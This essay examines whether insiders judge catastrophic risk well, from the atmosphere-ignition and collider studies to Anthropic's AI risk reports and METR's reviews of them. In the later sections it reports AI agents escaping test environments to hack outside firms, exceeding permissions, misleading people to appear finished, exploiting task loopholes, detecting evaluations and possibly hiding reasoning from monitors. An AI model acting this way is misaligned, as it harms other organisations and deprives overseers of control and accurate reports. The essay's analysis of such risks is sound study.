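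The German loan study comes closest to measuring typical accuracy, because it includes the loans that were repaid. However, it covers only five years, beginning in a financial crisis, and a mistaken default estimate leads to financial losses rather than deaths. There is no similar sample for dangerous plants or machines. Physicists who judged their particle colliders safe have been right so far, but that record doesn't show whether their estimates were accurate or they were lucky. A fair test would take every safety estimate that a regulator received in a given year and follow them all for decades, including those for plants that had no accidents.

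## Should assessors be trusted more because they would die too?

A physicist or AI developer who wrongly dismisses a risk of human extinction would die along with everyone else, whereas NASA's managers did not fly on the Shuttle and bankers survive their bad loans. Some people find this reassuring, because they think the people running such a project do not want to die and so have every reason to estimate the probability of a catastrophe correctly.

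Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to this argument when he told reporters that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", according to Fortune (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect many readers to raise the same argument against their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill us all. They answer it in an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*.

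### From wanting to live to judging well

Extinction would kill the developers, but most smaller disasters would not. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that killed a million people, its developers would probably survive.

Developers presumably want to live, but wanting to live can also be a reason to take the risk. *Focusing on longevity research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of them hope AI will save them from ordinary death. Suppose a researcher expects to live for 40 more years without advanced AI and 400 with it, unless it kills her immediately. If she cares only about her expected years of life, she will favour building it at any risk below 90%, even if she knows the risk exactly.

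The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who want to live will estimate the risk accurately, since a better estimate may not change what a developer does. An engineer who thinks her industry has a 20% chance of causing extinction might only reduce it to 19.99% by resigning, because others would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning explains part of what developers do, but they put more weight on self-deception and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls first assuming that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry, then concluding after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

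Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction. If a project goes ahead and nothing happens, the people who called it safe will look right, even if the risk was 20%. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the first atomic test in 1945 on whether it would wipe out all life on Earth, though nobody could have collected on a bet that it would.

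A project's critics would die too, so exposure is no reason to trust an insider's estimate over theirs. Strictly speaking, nobody can assess extinction risk independently, because everyone has a stake in whether extinction happens. Insiders have more private information than critics, but also a larger stake in what the assessment concludes, because their salaries, shares and reputations depend on the project.

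Being exposed to a risk affects whether people accept it more than how accurately they estimate it, and they may still accept large risks. Suppose an engineer would accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of death for $10, and larger risks at the same rate. She would then accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying for a project that pays her $100,000. If the project exposed all eight billion people to that risk, compensating them at the same rate would take $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The engineer may fear death as much as anyone and estimate the risk perfectly, but she gets the payment while other people bear most of the risk.

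For the same reason, continuing to build AI does not show that developers think it is safe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

LeCun's version also requires developers to recognise a danger in time. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents did this during an evaluation, when developers are supposed to find out whether a system is safe.

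### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, and others examined the idea and rejected it, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a secret report from 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, mainly as radiation from its electrons. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately chose assumptions that made the reaction look more likely to spread, and the loss was still larger at every temperature. At the highest temperatures the loss was only about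 1.6 times the gain, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. They also mentioned a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls the analysis of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere fairly definitive. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a figure. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Compton and Bethe would both have died if the atmosphere had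 ignited, but they still disagreed about how likely that was.

A risk of three in a million was no worse for Compton personally than a day's driving, but it meant about 7,000 expected deaths across the world's population at the time. However, he also had to consider what might happen if Germany built a bomb first.

### The collider studies

In 1999, newspapers reported fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One fear was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into strange matter. In July the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced that scientists had found "no chance" of disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*.

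Marburger also appointed four particle physicists to examine the question. They concluded that existing evidence firmly excluded a catastrophe, as Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC* reported. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner later objected that the panel's members either planned to take part in the experiments or had a deep interest in them, according to the International Business Times.

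The panel argued, in part, that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave. A group at the European laboratory CERN calculated another limit from the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were that high.

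| Source of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions, revised version | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

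The Brookhaven panel described the limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that its main result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, running it for 50 million decades would probably destroy the Earth. These physicists and their families would have died in the catastrophe, yet they made elementary mistakes about its probability.

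The figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and Kent stresses that they are all compatible with a risk of zero. The panel also considered its theoretical arguments sufficient without them. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew the reassuring descriptions. But Kent believes the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version, and he knows of no attempt to seek approval again. He wants experts with no stake in the experiments to join such debates. They would have no stake in a particular verdict, though they would still have one in the Earth's survival.

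Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, similarly argues that a government agency should not decide whether the risk from its own experiment is acceptable, just as a judge cannot hear a case involving a company she partly owns. He expects some scientists to reply that assessing a risk is ordinary science, in which proper methods protect against bias. The mistakes over RHIC suggest that this protection is unreliable.

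The blogger akkartik (2008) contrasts LA-602, which he sees as the work of curious people investigating a question, with the RHIC study, which he calls public relations. Both groups would have died if they were wrong, so exposure can't explain the difference in tone, but audience might. Konopinski and his colleagues wrote in secret for other scientists, while the Brookhaven panel addressed a worried public about a machine nearly ready to run. Two reports are too few to settle the matter, though, and LA-602 appeared after several atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the air.

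### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety study gives the probability of a catastrophe only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then

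(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is much harder to estimate, and the overall risk estimate depends heavily on it. If a reader has other good reasons to think a catastrophe impossible, finding a flaw in one argument need not raise their estimate of the risk much.

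The RHIC studies also had a subtler flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Fear of death doesn't help people notice an error they don't suspect. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout trapped the bomb's firing crew in their bunker and killed a Japanese fisherman.

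Several independent arguments give better protection. The safety study for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable ones without a charge would already have destroyed certain dense stars. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure that a long argument contains no mistake, even with several lines of reasoning.

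This correction matters most for very small estimates. At a stated risk of 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference, and the error could just as easily be an overestimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

### Warnings against interest

Insiders' statements can be more informative when they go against their own interests. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is seriously dangerous. She expects insiders to warn the public with probability 0.3 if it is dangerous and 0.05 if it is not. After a warning, the chance of danger becomes

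(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%

If the insiders stay silent, the estimated risk falls only to about 7.6%. Their silence is weak evidence of safety because most of them would keep quiet whether or not there was a danger, perhaps to protect their jobs.

The result depends on how often insiders would warn about a safe project.

| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
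|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 18% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

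The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests, because they had read the same arguments, knew of the same incident and could see which of their colleagues had signed. If each signature were instead an independent warning as informative as the one in the first row, two would raise the estimate from 10% to 80% and three would raise it to 96%.

The letter was also more cautious than some headlines suggested. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it asked for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, so someone who thinks AI is probably safe could easily sign it. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as urging the government to slow AI development.

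Signing also did not clearly go against the signatories' interests. OpenAI issued its own statement in support, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so its employees were agreeing with their employer. The companies risked little by endorsing a slowdown that would apply to their competitors too.

Resigning usually costs more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. His warning is harder to dismiss than one from someone who moves straight to a rival, as Jan Leike did that year when he left OpenAI, criticised its approach to safety and joined Anthropic.

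But a resignation doesn't necessarily mean that someone's estimate is higher than their colleagues'. One researcher may leave over a 1% risk while another stays despite estimating it at 20%. William Saunders, who also left OpenAI in 2024, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he could have accepted the first atomic test because the evidence of its safety was overwhelming, but would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. Resignations also reflect a selection effect, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Among thousands of employees, a few will greatly overestimate the danger, and they are the most likely to leave.

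### Warnings that help the company

Critics of the AI companies reply that talk of extinction is good for business because it advertises how powerful the products are and can encourage governments to adopt rules that mainly burden competitors. Shortly before the letter appeared, for example, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Willison notes that Amodei also denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

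Companies' warnings are not evidence of danger if they would warn just as often about safe products, as in the table's last row. But advertising does not explain every warning. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* documents that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said AI could cause human extinction. Most other technology executives have not said this, though they have products to sell too. Some researchers gave similar warnings before these companies existed.

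*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that executives' motives show how far to trust them but are weak evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Someone who can judge the technical arguments should do so rather than rely on motives. Others have to decide how much weight to give the speaker, and a self-interested warning may deserve none. Ignoring it would leave the estimate at 10% rather than lower it.

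## How do AI developers' assessments of their own models compare with outside reviews?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several assessments of how dangerous its own models are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed some of these assessments, usually with access to non-public material. In each of five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk but often doubted that Anthropic's evidence was good enough to establish it.

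METR does not sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to want a reassuring answer. But it depends on developers for access, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

### What a risk report claims

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its AI models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers. One is sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Another is automated research that speeds up technical progress to a dangerous degree. The other two are help with making known chemical and biological weapons and help with making new ones. For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, then rates the remaining risk. The report includes models that only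 Anthropic's staff use.

The ratings are phrases such as "very low but not negligible" rather than probabilities, so two assessors can agree on "very low" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in a million. Without probabilities, nobody can grade the ratings with a scoring rule. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they called it a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk rather than arguing that it met a standard set in advance.

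Evidence about sabotage has to cover misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developers would object to. Anthropic argued that the training methods for its model Claude Opus 4.6 were unlikely to produce dangerous aims and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims and could not carry out complicated plans without writing down its reasoning, where monitors could see it.

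By August 2026, Anthropic had made this argument more formal. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the structure. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and for each kind calculates

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Multiplying like this can mislead in the same way as the Kansas laboratory's estimate did, because the factors are connected. Suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and safeguards would miss 20% of the harm. The risk is then 0.4% of the full harm. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that models can hide much more than the developer thinks, and that in this case the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% and safeguards miss 90% of the harm. The risk becomes

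(0.95 × 0.4%) + (0.05 × 18%) ≈ 1.3%

or about three times as much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models were better at concealment than it believes.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after reading an unredacted version of the report and sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published its review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

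Anthropic revised the report after METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If training penalises a model for writing down objectionable reasoning, the model may continue that reasoning without writing it down, and monitors will miss it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. It did not properly examine the private information it already had until METR asked for details, and it then found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

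The published version of METR's review listed three significant and nine minor problems, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it out. METR thought this unlikely, and doubted that such a limited model could do much harm. A separate team inside Anthropic also reviewed the report and endorsed the rating. Bowman and colleagues said they largely agreed with both reviews.

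In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and again accepted the company's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had considered eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of five routes and mostly agreed on the other three. But it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned aims.

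METR had two main objections. First, Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial tests without closely studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, which would make good test results weaker evidence. Second, Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and most of it came from a small survey of employees. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

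### A survey of 16 employees

The survey was even more important to Anthropic's case on automated research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them thought it could.

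METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or had become more sceptical on reflection. One never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

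Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the other 11, though some of them might also have misread the question. Correcting mistakes in only one direction lowers the total even if each correction is right. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The choice of answers was a bigger problem, because the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the survey would have recorded that nobody thought it could. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people state any percentage. It also objected to the survey's framing, because employees could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher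 danger level. METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, based on its earlier research on software developers.

METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Ruling out full automation does not rule out a large speedup in research, which could happen if AI models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more than its method, which could give the same reassuring answer about a more dangerous future model.

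### How much METR's agreement is worth

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than a matching, fully independent estimate would be. METR started from Anthropic's claims and marked whether it agreed with each one, instead of estimating the risk first. People who start from someone else's answer often stay close to it. Much of METR's evidence also came from Anthropic, so if Anthropic overlooked a fact, METR could have missed it too.

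Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing the May review, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared. Unlike the lenient auditors in Gujarat, METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer mainly trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

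### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

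In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

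When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely exceeded their permissions or misled people to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for a time to test its monitoring, and defeated it with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because their written reasoning would reveal the attempt.

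These findings do not contradict Anthropic's "very low" ratings, though they sound more alarming. The ratings concern catastrophes, and a small rogue deployment that a company finds and stops is not one.

METR disclosed that any company could leave the exercise without the public finding out, until the company approved the release of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

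The companies' right to withdraw without public disclosure creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials. If a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and withdrawn, the public would have seen the same report. However, the four companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second round by early November.

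### The incidents of 2026

From July 2026, developers disclosed cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually took part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

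None of these incidents was the kind of catastrophe the assessments were about, and a catastrophe can be very unlikely even if smaller mishaps are common. The incidents' relevance to an assessment also depends on which models it covered.

| Assessment | Models covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both: sabotage risk very low |
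| Anthropic's sabotage report, February 2026, and METR's review, March | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Both: very low but not negligible |
| Anthropic's report on automated research, February 2026, and METR's review, May | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models | Both: very low |
| METR's study of four companies, May 2026 | The most capable internal models in February and March | Small rogue deployments plausible, but not ones that would be very hard to stop |

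One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when Anthropic later rated the model and METR agreed with the rating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed some records, including the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR.

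METR's confidence in March had rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That record still held, because the January incident took place in a test. But the absence of known incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to serious unauthorised actions, and that such a model would have an 80% chance of causing an incident within a few weeks. If the company would notice 90% of incidents, hearing of none lowers the outsider's estimate to 3%. If it would notice only 20%, the estimate falls only to 8.5%.

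METR had pointed out this weakness in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Casual checks would not have been enough, because there were only three incidents in 141,000 records, and someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had a 98% chance of finding none.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. This is reassuring, but an AI model reviewing the work of closely related models may miss the same problems they would. Ghanem and Al-Bander raise this concern about auditors who share tools.

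The other three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Neither Anthropic's February ratings nor METR's reviews of those ratings covered Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, so these incidents cannot show that the ratings were wrong.

All four incidents are also weak evidence of dangerous aims. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The incidents are better evidence of careless testing, by outside organisations as well as developers. An outside partner had built all four tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorised actions during its own tests of Mythos 5.

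But a company has an interest in blaming the configuration. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin writes that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that statement.

METR's study of the four companies fits the summer's events better than the catastrophe ratings do. METR had described agents that overstep their limits on hard tasks and warned that more robust rogue deployments would soon become more plausible. Within two months, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised attack. This counts somewhat in METR's favour, although the word "plausibly" is so cautious that a summer without incidents would not have proved METR wrong.

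Outsiders also cannot account for incidents they have not heard about. OpenAI seems to have known about one incident months before the public did, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's account of misalignment covers deliberate harm but not honest mistakes or sloppy work. He thinks most of the harm in the OpenAI incident was a by-product of what the agents were trying to do. If he is right, Anthropic's report may understate the danger by leaving things out, as the Reactor Safety Study did.

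It is hard to say how far the incidents should have changed anyone's rating, because Anthropic had not said beforehand what it expected. In March, METR complained that Anthropic never indicated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. METR also found few testable predictions about what Opus 4.6 could do. A forecast of the number of unauthorised break-ins over the next six months, for example, would have been easy to check.

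### Ratings that went up

Anthropic has an interest in appearing safe, yet its rating of the risk from misalignment rose during 2026. In February, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them a significant danger with that model, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

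In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's argument as still supporting "very low" and thinks the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar allowance for the chance that an argument is flawed.

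Anthropic's rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also got worse. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic revised this rating after disclosing that it had missed a gap in one of its safeguards for 11 months. The gap probably already existed when Anthropic published its February ratings. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, and an outsider reading them could hardly have detected a gap that Anthropic itself had missed.

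These admissions make Anthropic's reports more believable, but they seem to have had few consequences for the company. A German bank that raised its estimate of a borrower's risk had to hold more capital. Anthropic raised its own risk estimate from "very low" to "low" and, Axios reported, did not broadly slow its development. In February, it had already described all its main risks as "low" and argued that the benefits of its work justified them.

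Anthropic also decided not to release Model 2, which seems more capable than its best public model. That could be a more expensive sign of caution, but the reason is unclear. Mowshowitz suggests the model may be too specialised to sell, or that Anthropic may think it is too dangerous or likely to speed up other developers. He was generally critical of the August report but surprised by how many of its own mistakes Anthropic had disclosed.

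David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His complaint was mainly about the companies' culture, so it does not show that any particular figure in the reports was wrong, but he made it knowing how OpenAI produced them.

### When METR looked more closely

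METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto publication and did not use it. The reviewers questioned the report's methods but accepted that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. METR has also had trouble staffing this work. Business Standard reports that Barnes, who runs METR, said it was struggling to hire researchers even though it had raised money.

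METR had extensive access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR also estimated that AI capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two estimates are compatible because Anthropic gave only a minimum, but METR's central estimate was higher, and METR was more willing to say that the models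 might have crossed the threshold.

This comparison suggests that METR's earlier agreement may have depended partly on how little it could see, but a single case cannot show that greater access makes outside reviewers more critical. Readers cannot fully check the new estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

### Claims about what models can do

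Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their models' capabilities. A powerful model attracts customers, but the same ability can make it look dangerous in a risk report. By the time METR published its November review, Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news that AI was doubling the pace of research, but people worried about safety would not. Readers can't tell from a cautious figure such as "at least 1.5 times" which audience mattered more to the developer.

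Some errors make a developer's own model look more dangerous, which carelessness could easily cause but wishful thinking would not. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 performed worryingly well in a test of whether it could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiment had technical problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less concerned about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

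Outside tests can also favour the large developers. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for an xAI model and 62.8% for a Google DeepMind model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It is also developing tests with Nvidia, but this does not seem to have made it lenient, since an Nvidia model did worst in another test, of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

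In its study of the four companies, METR put little weight on tests of how models tend to behave. A low score might mean that a model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it can tell it is being tested. Outside testers face this problem as much as developers do.

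## Do people inside AI companies forecast AI better than people outside?

Nobody can yet check whether Anthropic and METR were right to call the risk of a catastrophe "very low" or "low". But people inside and outside AI companies have also made checkable forecasts, such as how well AI will do on a mathematics test by a certain date or how much code it will write. The accuracy of these forecasts gives some evidence of who understands AI better, although someone who predicts test scores well may still misjudge the risk of extinction.

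### Extinction by 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters estimated the dangers facing humanity. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly about world politics. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median estimates for AI, quoting the Economist:

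| By the end of the century | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Many AI specialists do not work for an AI company, so this is only a rough comparison of insiders with outsiders. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is close to or above the specialists' figure.

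Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which group was more accurate. The specialists' median forecast implies a 97% chance that AI does not cause extinction this century, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. That outcome is therefore only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the specialists'.

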